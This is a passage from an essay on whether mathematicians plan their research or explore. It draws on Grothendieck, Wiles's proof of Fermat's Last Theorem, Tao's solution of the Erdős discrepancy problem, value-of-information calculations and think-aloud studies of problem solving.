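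He doesn't describe the discovery itself as planned. He built an intuition for these spaces over years, starting as an undergraduate, and "after a while" he made his conjecture.

### A nut in water

Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s, also thought that a theorem should come from a larger understanding. McLarty (2003), in *The Rising Sea*, translates a passage in which Grothendieck compares a theorem to a nut. One can hammer a chisel against the shell at different points until it cracks, or soak the nut for weeks or months, rubbing it now and then, until the shell opens under the pressure of a hand. Grothendieck preferred the second way. He also compared the unknown to a stretch of hard ground, where the sea comes in so quietly that nothing seems to happen until the water surrounds it.

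His main example of a hard nut came from André Weil. The equation x² + y² = 3 has no solution in whole numbers. But if x² + y² − 3 only has to be a multiple of 5, then x = 3 and y = 3 will do, because 9 + 9 − 3 = 15. This amounts to arithmetic with the five possible remainders. Larger finite number systems, with 25 elements, 125 and so on, are built on these five, and in 1949 Weil made conjectures about how the number of solutions grows from one system to the next.

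The simplest case is a line with one extra point at infinity, which has 5 + 1 points in the first system, 25 + 1 in the second and 125 + 1 in the third. Over the complex numbers, the same line becomes a sphere. For some other equations the complex version is the surface of a doughnut, and the formula has two more terms, one for each way round the doughnut. Weil conjectured that something like this is always true, so that the number of solutions in finite arithmetic depends on the holes in a continuous shape.

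Topologists detect holes with a method called cohomology. McLarty says that if it had worked on Weil's finite sets of points, the conjectures would have reduced to a pair of graduate exercises. The method fails there because separate points have no holes in the usual sense. Jean-Pierre Serre explained the conjectures to Grothendieck in terms of cohomology around 1955, and Grothendieck later said they could "hook" him only in those terms.

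Mathematicians calculated the cohomology of a space from objects on it called sheaves. Nobody knew what could take the place of sheaves on Weil's spaces. Grothendieck ignored what sheaves are made of and asked how they relate to one another. From this he learned what method of calculation the new theory would use before anyone knew what objects would replace sheaves. He outlined this work in a letter to Serre in February 1955 and published it in a 1957 paper.

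Grothendieck worked out what a whole theory had to do before he built it, just as the solver who looked for a prime bigger than n worked out what her number N had to do before she chose it. Pierre Deligne, his student, said that a typical Grothendieck proof is a long series of trivial steps in which nothing seems to happen, and yet at the end there is a highly non-trivial theorem. Someone who judged each step by how close it came to proving Weil's conjectures would probably have given up early, but Grothendieck knew which problem he was working toward.

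Grothendieck said that most of his ideas from 1955 to 1970 came from Serre, whose style he thought the opposite of his own. McLarty says that this includes every major step toward the Weil conjectures.

Deligne settled the last and hardest of them in 1974. According to *The Generalist* (2014), a post on the blog The Big Questions, he relied largely on Grothendieck's theory but used something like a chisel at the last minute, and Grothendieck was disappointed. The post suggests that Grothendieck cared less about solving the conjectures than about testing his belief that any hard problem becomes easy if you generalise enough. If so, his disappointment shows what he wanted, much as devaluing a rat's food shows whether the rat was acting to get it. A mathematician who wanted only the theorem would have been content with any proof. But this is one writer's view of Grothendieck's feelings, and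 people can be disappointed for several reasons at once.

### Solving problems and building theories

Many mathematicians recognise a milder version of the difference. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Gowers asks readers whether they agree more that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, or that the point of understanding mathematics is to become better able to solve problems. He thinks most mathematicians would find some truth in both statements, but many would not agree with them equally. He places Atiyah on the side of theory and the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős on the side of problem-solving. Erdős left an enormous number of problems and solutions but is less associated with theories.

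Gowers is describing priorities, and says it would be ridiculous to claim that anyone does only one kind of work. He adds that in some branches of mathematics, progress often comes from combining many existing results, so it helps to know a great deal. But in graph theory, the study of networks, he thinks nobody makes progress by sitting in an armchair and trying to understand graphs better.

Problem-solvers gain understanding too, as one of Erdős's proofs illustrates. Suppose we join every pair of a hundred points with a red or blue line, and we want no ten points to be joined entirely in one colour. Designing such a colouring is hard, so we toss a coin to colour each line. Ten points have 45 lines between them, so the chance that all 45 match is 2 in 2⁴⁵, or 1 in about 17.6 trillion. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose the ten points, so the average number of single-coloured sets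 of ten is about 0.98. Because this is below 1, some colouring must have none.

The proof doesn't produce that colouring, but it taught mathematicians that a random choice will often work when the best examples seem likely to be evenly spread out. Gowers says the proof is famous for this lesson, not for its difficulty or applications. Someone who understands the principle can immediately solve problems she otherwise couldn't. In combinatorics, he argues, vague principles like this one organise the subject as general theorems do in more theoretical subjects.

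### Aiming at something nobody yet understands

Atiyah's point that nobody can predict a completely new idea applies to new understanding too. In *About the title*, a mathematician who blogs under a pseudonym says that no experienced adviser could have planned his research in advance. Still, he recommends his style to people who like it, and tells them that they can't predict when they will discover something interesting, but they will discover something. That is a forecast, though it doesn't specify the discovery.

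Such a forecast may be enough to plan with. Suppose a mathematician has twenty problems she would like to solve and a 1% chance of solving each. She could spend a year learning a theory that would raise each chance to 2%, which adds 0.2 to her expected number of solutions. Or she could spend the year on one problem and raise her chance of solving it to 11%, which adds 0.1. She should learn the theory, even though she can't say which problem it will help with or how. Her difficulty is estimating the percentages. For a theory in a textbook she can ask people who have used it, but for one that nobody has built she has little to go on except how similar efforts turned out.

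This view treats understanding as a collection of abilities, and *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) argues that we should think of it that way. A teacher asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems he can apply. Avigad, a logician, thinks this also explains why mathematicians so often prove a theorem again, which would be pointless if they only wanted to know that it was true. Richard Dedekind published four versions of his proof of one theorem about number systems that resemble the whole numbers, and Huh spent two years looking for a nicer proof of something he had already proved. This habit of reproving theorems is better evidence for Thurston's view than his own testimony, because we can see it in what mathematicians publish.

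Avigad's example is that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 8² + 1². Anyone can check this by multiplying out (a² + b²)(c² + d²) and rearranging the result into (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)², but the rearrangement seems like luck. The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. The norm of a + bi is the product of a + bi and its mirror image a − bi, which is a² + b². When we multiply two such numbers, their norms multiply too, so the product of two sums of two squares is the norm of another such number, and therefore a sum of two squares.

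A reader who has understood the second proof can extend it to a new case. If she replaces i with a square root of −2, the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4². She could have set out to gain this kind of ability without knowing how the proof would go.

Planning is harder if a mathematician wants understanding for its own sake, as the first of Gowers's two statements suggests. She would have to compare how good different kinds of understanding are, and what she values may change as she learns. For example, someone who knew only the first seven ways to think of a derivative would see no reason to want the thirty-seventh.

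So mathematicians can plan for understanding to the extent that they can describe it beforehand. Thurston had the easiest case, because he already had the understanding he wanted to give others. Grothendieck didn't have the theory he wanted, but he had a list of things it must do. Before K-theory, Atiyah had neither, and he could only seek out people who were likely to have ideas.

Avigad also reports a proposal by the philosophers Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris that to understand a proof you must see it as carrying out a rational plan. If they are right, we should expect mathematicians who want their readers to understand a proof to present it as planned, whether or not its discoverer had a plan.

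### The residue and the product

Thurston's view has become popular again now that AI systems are solving open problems. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, finished in August 2026, soon after OpenAI announced its ten solutions, Collas (2026) calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product. He argues that universities and funders have long paid for theorems and proofs because they can count them, and that the cost of producing them is now falling toward zero while understanding remains scarce. He thinks the important human contribution is deciding which questions and definitions are worth having, and that people can learn to do this only by doing research.

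Collas sees foliations as a precedent. If one person's theorems could empty a field in two years, he says, a much faster source of theorems could do it on a larger scale. He blames the rate of production, but Thurston blamed his own way of writing and the shortage of credit for others. A system that proves theorems quickly might also explain them well, which would fix the problem with the writing but not the shortage of credit. Collas hopes that AI tools will help newcomers learn difficult subjects.

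Collas's claim that machines add nothing to what the field understands depends partly on how he defines understanding. He says in a footnote that he means human understanding, and he leaves open whether a machine could have its own. Avigad defines understanding by abilities, whether they belong to a student, an algorithm, a neural network or a community. By that definition, a system that proves hard theorems already has some understanding, and we would have to ask what else it can do. Collas concedes that nothing we know of prevents a machine from proposing its own definitions. He says somebody must still recognise a good one, but he doesn't prove that this has to be a person.

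### How typical Thurston was

People quote Thurston's essay as if he spoke for the profession. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, count more than 900 citations of it, while hardly anyone in education or philosophy quotes the other well-known mathematicians who answered Jaffe and Quinn. They point out that Thurston was defending his decision to talk about results in public before publishing full proofs. He said that nobody could check the proofs until he had taught people the ideas. Strictly, this applies only to someone far ahead of everyone else. Thurston himself said that practice varies between fields, and that written documents probably matter more in algebraic fields than in his.

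Mathematicians also agree about proofs less than one might expect. Hanna and Larvor describe a survey in which 112 mathematicians rated a proof from a book of famously beautiful ones. The answers fell into three quite different groups, and a majority rated the proof below the midpoint for beauty. In another survey, 29 of 109 mathematicians judged an elementary calculus proof valid and 80 judged it invalid. The first result is a problem for Poincaré and Hadamard's view that a sense of beauty guides research, because it suggests that this sense would lead different people in different directions. But both surveys covered finished proofs, not what mathematicians are trying to achieve.

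The clearest disagreement with Thurston is about how mathematicians know that a proof is right. Thurston thought people check proofs well by thinking about the ideas, and that fully formal proofs were mostly irrelevant for the time being. Vladimir Voevodsky, another Fields medallist, came to use a computer program that checked every step of his mathematics, so he no longer went home worrying about mistakes. John Harrison, who works on such programs, called the traditional social process "an anachronism". Hanna and Larvor say nobody denies that understanding is important. That leaves room to disagree about whether it matters more than theorems.

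Thurston's career may have made him untypical in a more practical way. He says he was in a position not to feel a strong need for more credit. A mathematician looking for her first permanent job would probably not get it if she held back theorems so that others could prove them.

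## Fixed goals pursued by exploration: Wiles and Tao

Like Thurston, Andrew Wiles was secure enough in his career to hold back theorems. He was a professor at Princeton in 1986 when he dropped all his other research for a single problem, and for six years he told almost nobody except his wife. His target was definite, yet he compares the work to feeling his way around a dark house. Perhaps mathematicians who say they search toward goals and those who say they wander are describing the same activity at different scales. Wiles had one aim for years and explored from day to day to reach it. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, did the reverse in September 2015, when he found a target through a chance remark and worked straight toward it for about a week.

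### Why Wiles waited

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. For n = 2 there are many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Pierre de Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century to have a proof, but nobody has ever found it. Wiles found the problem in a library book when he was ten. In his early teens he tried to prove it using the mathematics he thought Fermat would have known, and at college he studied eighteenth- and nineteenth-century methods.

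Wiles stopped working on Fermat's Last Theorem when he became a researcher. In NOVA's interview *Solving Fermat*, he explains that the only techniques anyone had were 130 years old and didn't seem to get to the root of the problem, so he could have spent years getting nowhere. He thinks it is fine to work on a problem you never solve if it produces interesting mathematics along the way, but he didn't expect this one to. He joined his supervisor, John Coates, in studying elliptic curves instead.

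An elliptic curve consists of the solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, one of which is x = 3, y = 5. In the 1950s Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura suspected that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is "modular", meaning it corresponds to a modular form. Modular forms are functions with an enormous number of symmetries, similar in kind to those of Poincaré's functions.

In 1985 Gerhard Frey connected Taniyama and Shimura's conjecture to Fermat's Last Theorem. If a, b and c solved Fermat's equation with exponent p, the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) would be so strange that it apparently couldn't be modular. Ken Ribet proved in 1986 that it couldn't be. He was trying to extend a partial result when a colleague, Barry Mazur, told him that he had already done all he needed. Anyone who proved the conjecture would therefore prove Fermat's Last Theorem too, because a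 solution to Fermat's equation would produce a curve that the conjecture rules out.

Wiles heard about Ribet's result at a friend's house that summer and went home to work on the conjecture. Nobody knew how to approach it, so a proof still didn't look close. But the conjecture was a central problem in his field, and he could now expect partial results to be worth having even if he never finished. He also says the new problem was "professionally acceptable", so he was forecasting what other mathematicians would think as well as what he might prove.

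Other experts with the same facts decided differently. Coates thought he probably wouldn't see a proof in his lifetime, and Ribet didn't think about trying to find one.

### One dark room after another

Wiles compares doing mathematics to entering a dark mansion. You "stumble around bumping into the furniture" in the first room until you know where each piece is. After six months or so you find the light switch and see where you were, then move to the next room. He says the breakthroughs couldn't happen without the months of stumbling, much as Poincaré insisted that sudden ideas need days of effort first.

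In *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles* (Raussen, 2016), Wiles says that one can state the conjecture in geometric, arithmetic or analytic terms, and that nobody knew which branch of mathematics the answer would come from. People had proved some cases, but only by using analysis. Wiles went straight for arithmetic, partly because it was what he knew, and he thinks he was a little lucky. He describes the choice as an instinct and not as a comparison, though a planner might have made the same choice, since learning enough analysis to try the other route could have taken years.

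Wiles spent the first two years looking for a strategy. One natural idea was to show that there are as many modular elliptic curves as elliptic curves. Both collections are infinite, so a proof would have to sort them into packets and compare the packets, but nobody had found a way to count what was in them. Three years into the work, Wiles found that he could count if he replaced the curves with Galois representations, which record how certain symmetries act on some of a curve's points. To finish the comparison, he still needed an equation called a class number formula.

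He tried to derive the formula from Iwasawa theory, which he had studied as a graduate student, and was stuck for months. At a conference in the summer of 1991, Coates told him about a paper by a student, Matthias Flach, who had made a start on this formula using ideas of Victor Kolyvagin. Wiles thought it was "tailor-made" for him. He put the old approach aside completely and spent his days and nights extending Flach's result.

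By the spring of 1993, Wiles's argument, which studied curves using the prime 3, covered all but a few families of curves. While glancing at a paper by Mazur, he noticed a sentence about a nineteenth-century construction and realised that he could switch to the prime 5, which would connect the remaining curves to others he had already proved modular. He then worked out the details.

At each stage Wiles had a definite subgoal. He wanted a way to count, then a formula, then a trick for the leftover curves. His methods were much less definite. He looked for patterns, did small calculations, and changed old arguments slightly. Sometimes he had to find something completely new, and he says it is a mystery where that comes from. Two of the decisive ideas came to him by luck, one from a remark and the other from a sentence in a paper. Both were useful because he already knew what he was missing.

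He also planned his working conditions. He kept the project secret because he expected that too many spectators would destroy his concentration. Early in 1993 he told one colleague, Nick Katz, and checked the argument by presenting it in a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves", without mentioning Fermat. The students drifted away within a few weeks, leaving only Katz in the audience. In the NOVA documentary *The Proof* (1997), Katz says that it is pretty much impossible to follow such material if you don't know what it is for. The steps made sense as parts of a search, but the students couldn't tell what Wiles was looking for.

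### The gap and the method he had dropped

Wiles announced his proof in lectures at Cambridge in 1993, and Katz spent July and August checking the manuscript line by line for a journal. He emailed Wiles a question or two nearly every day. One of them seemed harmless, but by the end of September Wiles knew it had exposed a fault in the way he had extended Flach and Kolyvagin's method.

Wiles could modify the argument in many natural ways, any of which might have worked. Peter Sarnak, another Princeton colleague, compares Wiles's attempts to fitting a carpet that is too big for the room, so that whenever he got it down in one corner it came up in another. Early in 1994 Wiles spent three months going through all the possible modifications with Richard Taylor, a former student, and by the end was convinced that none of them would work.

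In September he looked at the method one more time to pinpoint why it failed and set his mind at rest. He wasn't trying to repair it. On the morning of 19 September, he saw that the obstacle was exactly what he had needed three years earlier to make Iwasawa theory work. He stared at the idea in disbelief for twenty minutes. During the day he kept coming back to his desk to see if it was still there, and he checked it again the next morning before telling his wife.

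Wiles also compares this kind of search to a squirrel that knows there are nuts at the top of one very tall tree, but not which tree. It runs thirty feet up one, doesn't like the look of it, comes down and tries another, and can spend its whole life like that. If somebody told it that the nuts weren't in any of the other trees, it would keep climbing the last one. Wiles concludes that ruling out the wrong things is crucial. The comparison fits the years before 1993 better than the repair in 1994, when he learned from the failure of one approach how to make another work that he had already abandoned.

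When Wiles switched to Flach's method in 1991, he made a reasonable forecast that turned out to be wrong. He told Raussen that other mathematicians have since made similar arguments work in every neighbouring case but not in the one he needed, and that nobody can really explain why.

### A comment under a blog post

Paul Erdős conjectured in the 1930s that in any infinite list of +1s and −1s, you can get a total as far from zero as you like by choosing a step d and adding the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, up to some stopping point. In the list +1, −1, +1, −1, and so on, a step of 1 only gives totals of 1 and 0, but a step of 2 picks out only −1s, so the total moves further from zero with each term.

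We can see why the conjecture is plausible by trying to keep every total between −1 and 1. Then for any step, the first two terms we reach must cancel, as must the third and fourth, and so on, or the total would reach 2 or −2. Suppose the first term is +1.

1. The 2nd term must be −1, to cancel the 1st.
2. The 4th must be +1, because a step of 2 reaches the 2nd and then the 4th.
3. The 3rd must be −1, to cancel the 4th.
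4. The 6th must be +1 (a step of 3), so the 5th is −1 and the 12th is −1 (a step of 6).
5. The 10th must be +1 (a step of 5), so the 9th is −1.

But a step of 3 reaches the 3rd, 6th, 9th and 12th terms, and the last two are both −1. So a list with no total beyond 1 can have at most eleven terms. According to the lecture notes *Erdős Discrepancy Problem* (2022), Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa showed by computer in 2014 that the limit for totals up to 2 is 1,160 terms. For totals up to 3, they found a list of 130,000 terms but didn't show that it was the longest.

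Tao had worked on the problem in 2010 with several dozen others in Polymath5, an online collaboration that Gowers had suggested. Scientific American's *Math Whiz Solves a Master's Riddle* reports that the project fizzled out in 2012. But the participants had shown that it was enough to consider multiplicative sequences, in which each term is the product of the terms at the prime factors of its position, so that the 15th is the 3rd times the 5th. (Strictly, they had to allow random sequences whose terms can be complex numbers of size 1.) In such a sequence, the total with a step of d is the ordinary running total multiplied by the dth term, so the step doesn't affect the total's size.

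On 6 September 2015 Tao wrote a blog post about a different problem. He, Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł had just proved a result about the sign patterns in one particular multiplicative sequence, and part of the argument resembled a Sudoku puzzle. Three days later a reader, Uwe Stroinski, a maths instructor in Germany, commented that this reminded him of Polymath5 and asked whether recent work by Matomäki and Radziwiłł might help there. The mathematician Gil Kalai retells the exchange in a comment under *Frogs and Lily Pads and Discrepancy* (2015), a post on a computer science blog. Tao replied that there was some surface similarity but doubted a real connection, because the technique worked for short stretches of a sequence and the discrepancy problem involves long ones. After a second reader repeated the question, Tao looked again and noticed that a conjecture of Peter Elliott's might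 imply Erdős's.

He then worked backward from the theorem he wanted. By 11 September he had published a derivation of Erdős's conjecture from a corrected version of Elliott's conjecture. Elliott's conjecture is roughly that, in a multiplicative sequence, the value at one place gives no information, on average, about the value a fixed distance further on, unless the sequence closely resembles one that repeats. Tao couldn't prove this, but he could prove a weaker version, which uses an average that gives less weight to later terms. He found that he could adapt the derivation to use the weaker version, and he submitted the proof on 17 September. According to the lecture notes, the answer came to him one afternoon while he was waiting for his son to finish a piano lesson.

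Tao (2015) lists three ingredients, two of which come from Polymath5, the abandoned project. Polymath5 supplied the reduction to multiplicative sequences. If the totals of such a sequence never got large, its nearby values would have to be related, because a run of +1s must give way to −1s to bring the total back. Tao's version of Elliott's conjecture then implies that the sequence resembles a repeating one. An extension of another Polymath5 argument shows that sequences of this kind have totals that do get large, contradicting the assumption.

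An example shows this last step. The sequence 1, −1, 0, repeated forever, has running totals of only 0 and 1, but Erdős's problem doesn't allow terms equal to 0. We can replace each 0 by dividing its position by 3 until the result is no longer divisible by 3, then using the term at that position. The running total up to N is then the number of 1s in N written in base 3. For example, 13 is 111 in base 3, so the total up to 13 is 3. The totals grow without limit, but extremely slowly.

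Tao came back to Erdős's problem by chance that September, but he had already spent months on it in 2010. Kalai notes that the participants in that earlier work had briefly considered a link of this sort. Stroinski's comment had much the same effect on Tao as Coates's remark about Flach had on Wiles.

### Tao's advice on getting stuck

In the career advice on his blog, Tao warns young mathematicians against focusing too early on one famous problem, and tells them to learn what their tools can and can't do. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that when a problem is hard for ten reasons, he first solves a version with only one of the difficulties, does the same for each of the others, and then tries to combine them. He compared this to playing a computer game with cheat codes.

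The discrepancy proof shows how useful such simplification can be. Tao relaxed Elliott's conjecture until he could prove it, and the weaker statement was enough for the proof. He also tried to prove the stronger version, without the special kind of average, but couldn't see how and published the weaker one. Someone who works this way is still pursuing a target, but keeps changing the immediate one.

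### Exploring as a planner would

Tao's simplified problems suggest a strong reply to the claim that the best research is wandering. Someone planning under uncertainty will often work on things that don't bring her closer to the goal, because they help her find out which way to go. A visitor looking for a house in a strange town may climb a hill in the wrong direction to see where the streets lead. On this view, Atiyah's conversations were a way of finding out which problems had become solvable, and even searching for novelty could be sensible when nobody knows what a promising step looks like.

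Decision theorists measure what such exploration is worth with a formula for the value of information:

VOI = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ E(U | a, r) − maxₐ E(U | a)

Here a stands for an option, r for a possible result of the test, P(r) for the probability of that result, and E(U | a, r) for how good she expects the outcome to be if she sees r and then chooses a. The first part of the formula is what she can expect if she tests and then takes whichever option looks best, and the second is what she can expect if she takes the best-looking option now.

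Suppose a mathematician has time for one serious attempt at a theorem. A known route has a 0.3 chance of success. She thinks there is a 0.25 probability that an untried route is excellent, with a 0.8 chance of success. Otherwise, its chance is 0.05. If she can't test the untried route first, its overall chance is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.2375, so she should take the known route.

Now suppose she can find out which kind of route it is, perhaps by trying it on an easy special case. With probability 0.25 she learns that it is excellent and takes it, and otherwise she returns to the known route. Her chance of success becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425. The test raises her chance by 0.125, ignoring the time it takes. If her chance is proportional to the time she has left, she could spend up to about 29% of her time on the test and still do better than without it.

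She gains by setting aside a route with a chance of 0.3 to test one that looks worse, though to an observer this might look like mere curiosity. The gain comes entirely from her uncertainty. If she had known that the untried route had a chance of 0.2375, testing it would have been pointless. The gain also grows with the number of problems to which the result applies. If the same result would guide her on five similar problems, the test would add 0.625 to the number of theorems she can expect to prove. This may be why exploration seems most worthwhile early in a career or a subject.

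The test's accuracy also matters, since an easy special case can mislead. If the test is right 80% of the time for either kind of route, her chance of success becomes 0.3625, and the test is worth half as much as a perfect one. If it is right only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing, because even after a good result the untried route would have a 0.3 chance of success, the same as the route she already has.

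### What would count against it

This reply is almost too flexible, because we can describe anything a person does as gathering information if we may decide afterwards what she hoped to learn and how likely she thought she was to learn it. We could say that Wiles took up the conjecture because he thought his chances were good, or because he thought they were poor but valued the theorem enormously. If he had left it alone, as Ribet did, we could have said that he thought his chances were poor and valued other things more. Since the reply would fit any career, we learn nothing about a particular career from it.

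This difficulty is general, because for any sequence of choices we can invent preferences that they satisfy perfectly, if only by supposing that the person wanted above all to do exactly what she did. So we have to fix the goal and the estimates before we look at the behaviour. We could ask the mathematician in the example to write down which theorem she wants and how likely she thinks each route is to succeed, and then see how she spends her time. If she explores as a planner would, she should do the following.

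- She should stop testing if somebody improves the known route until its chance is 0.8, because no result could then change her choice.
- She should skip a test that she thinks is right only 60% of the time.
- She should explore less when she has little time left to use what she learns.
- She should drop the untried route, and any test of it, if she learns that it can't prove her theorem.

If she keeps exploring in the same way through all of these changes, she isn't doing it to reach the goal she wrote down. She might be exploring for some other goal, as a defender of planning may say, but then he has to name that goal and make predictions from it too. If he changes the goal each time a prediction fails, no result could count against his claim.

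Wiles passes a rough version of this test over a period of years. He stopped working on Fermat when it seemed hopeless and started again when Ribet's result changed what the work would be worth. He also dropped Iwasawa theory when he heard of something that looked better. Tao passes too, since he was doubtful while he saw an obstacle and worked fast once he saw a way around it. Both changed direction when their expectations changed, unlike someone who works on whatever is in front of him.

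This doesn't show that they compared forecasts. Wiles says he was "electrified" when he heard Ribet's news, which doesn't sound like a calculation. Someone following the simple rule of pursuing whatever had just become more exciting would have made the same moves.

Wiles's last look at Flach's method, in September 1994, fits the formula less well. He believed the method couldn't be repaired, so he had little reason to expect that studying it again would change what he did. An exact account of the failure might have helped him decide whether to give up altogether. But he says he wanted peace of mind, and we have no other record of his reasons.

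### Curiosity that has outlived its purpose

The formula could explain curiosity even if curious people are not planning. An animal that investigates unfamiliar places may learn where food and danger are, so natural selection could favour animals that like investigating, even if they never forecast what they will find. The value of information would then explain why people are curious, but not why a particular mathematician spends an afternoon on dot patterns. Similarly, the usefulness of catching flies can explain why spiders build webs without any spider planning to catch them.

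Something similar can happen within one lifetime. A student may start looking for patterns because it helps her pass exams, and still do it for its own sake twenty years after her last one. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this "functional autonomy" in 1937, and gave the example of a former sailor who longs for the sea long after he has stopped earning his living on it.

The difference would show when something is interesting but not useful. People work through puzzle books that have the answers printed at the back. A mathematician who does such puzzles for an hour each evening learns little that will help with her research, so if she only wanted theorems, she would have reason to stop.

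But a curious person can also be a planner, like a robot that chooses each move by predicting how much it will learn. So we have to ask both what a curious mathematician wants to know and whether she chooses her next step by what she expects it to teach her. Tilda, with her dots, may want to know why the Ls fit but still draw whatever comes to mind.

Wiles chose Fermat's Last Theorem as a child because the problem captivated him, and he still advises people to pick the problem that matters most to them. He told NOVA that finishing the proof left him with melancholy as well as achievement and freedom, and that no other problem would mean the same to him. This suggests that he valued the search as well as the theorem, since someone who wanted only the theorem would have had nothing to miss. But fascination alone probably didn't decide what he worked on, because he left the problem alone for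 about ten years while he thought nobody had the tools for it.

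## What recordings of mathematicians at work show

Most of what we know about how Wiles worked comes from his own account, which he gave after he had succeeded. Poincaré's story about the omnibus and Atiyah's remarks about mathematical waters are also recollections. Some researchers have instead recorded mathematicians while they work. These recordings contain clearer evidence of looking ahead than any of the memoirs, but most cover only an hour or so.

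### What people get wrong about their own thinking

People tend to overestimate how well they foresaw events. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes of the trips were. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened. A mathematician who remembers expecting a method to work may be making the same mistake.

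People can also fail to notice what gave them an idea. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both at once, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to tie something heavy to one cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and brushed a cord so that it swung a little. Most then found the solution within a minute, but fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord when he asked how they had thought of it. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees and that the idea had come to him complete. Poincaré could have had a similar hint at Coutances without knowing it.

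In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many results like Maier's in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and added some of their own. They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, yet 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own thinking often name a cause that sounds plausible, as a stranger would.

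If they are right, mathematicians will tend to report inspiration or method depending on which they believe in, so asking more of them wouldn't settle which view is right. It wouldn't teach us much about failures either, because interviewers mostly choose people who have succeeded.

### Talking while working

Herbert Simon had used transcripts of students talking through logic exercises when he designed the General Problem Solver. In 1980 he and the psychologist Anders Ericsson defended this kind of evidence, called a think-aloud protocol. They argued that people can reliably say what they are paying attention to at the moment, because they don't have to remember it or work out what caused it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, by contrast, had to explain a choice afterwards, and they had probably never thought about its cause.

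Ericsson and Simon therefore advise researchers to ask people only to say what they are thinking, never to explain why. Having to give reasons makes people look for them, which changes how they work. In 2011 Ericsson, Mark Fox and Ryan Best combined 94 studies and found that people who thought aloud did about as well as people who worked in silence, while people who had to explain their thinking tended to do better.

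The method still misses a lot. People can only report what they are aware of, and an expert may recognise a familiar situation too quickly to notice any steps. Some researchers have also found that talking makes people worse at puzzles that need a sudden insight, though others have failed to find this. So if a mathematician says that an approach will lead to an awkward integral and drops it, we have good evidence that she looked ahead, but we can't conclude that a mathematician who says nothing of the kind didn't look ahead.

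### Twenty minutes on a triangle

Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who turned to studying how people learn mathematics, recorded college and high school students working on unfamiliar problems, often in pairs because partners talk to each other anyway. He divided each recording into episodes of reading the problem, analysing it, exploring, planning, carrying out a plan and checking the result, and drew a timeline of when each took place.

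Schoenfeld's slides, *Learning to Think Mathematically*, describe a typical attempt. Two students had to find the largest triangle whose corners all lie on a given circle, and to justify their answer. They correctly guessed that it has three equal sides, then spent twenty minutes calculating its area. When he asked how knowing the area would help them, they couldn't say.

Calculating the area of the equilateral triangle wouldn't have helped the students much. If the circle has radius 1, the area is about 1.3, but this doesn't show that every other triangle is smaller. To show that, suppose a triangle has two unequal sides. Sliding the corner between them along the circle to the point farthest from the third side makes the triangle taller on the same base, which increases its area. A triangle with two unequal sides is therefore never the largest. If the students had asked what they would do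 with the area before they started, they could have discovered that it wasn't a useful thing to calculate.

*Learning to think mathematically* describes more than a hundred recordings of students working on problems. In about 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose a direction and never reconsidered it. Schoenfeld contrasts them with a mathematics faculty member working on a difficult two-part problem. The mathematician could readily recall fewer of the relevant facts than most of the students, and he had plenty of bad ideas. But he spent more than half his time trying to make sense of the problem, and he kept commenting on his progress. At one point he said that he didn't know where to start, and analysed the problem for another two minutes. At another he said correctly that he needed only one particular technique to finish.

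In the first comment, the mathematician only reports that he was stuck. The second is a forecast, because he knew what the technique would give him before he used it. Much of what Schoenfeld admires in him is closer to the first, since he noticed when a path wasn't working and left it. He didn't need foresight for that, because he could learn that a path was bad by trying it for a few minutes.

Schoenfeld then tried to teach the habit. In his problem-solving course, students spent about a third of the time working in small groups while he walked around and asked what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help. Answering the last question requires looking ahead. At first they had no answers, but because he kept asking, they began to discuss the questions before he arrived. After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts were stubborn ones, and more succeeded. In one attempt, a pair spent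 eight and a half minutes on a complicated calculation, decided it wasn't helping, started again and soon found a solution.

Some of the improvement may have come from a semester of practice. The course also gives us a reason for caution about recordings, because Schoenfeld deliberately kept asking students for their reasons, which Ericsson and Simon tell researchers to avoid. If a researcher does the same with a mathematician, the recording may show more planning than she does when she is alone.

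Schoenfeld also describes an experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, who in 1979 gave people a map of an imaginary town and more errands than they could do in a day. As people planned, a decision about one errand often made them notice something about another, and sometimes a small detail led them to replace the overall plan. They seldom worked out a whole plan before filling in the details. The Hayes-Roths called this planning "opportunistic". Wiles did something similar when a sentence in Mazur's paper showed him how to deal with his remaining curves.

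*Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* applies Schoenfeld's episodes to a language model's reasoning traces, the texts it writes for itself while working toward an answer.

### Trying an approach in the imagination

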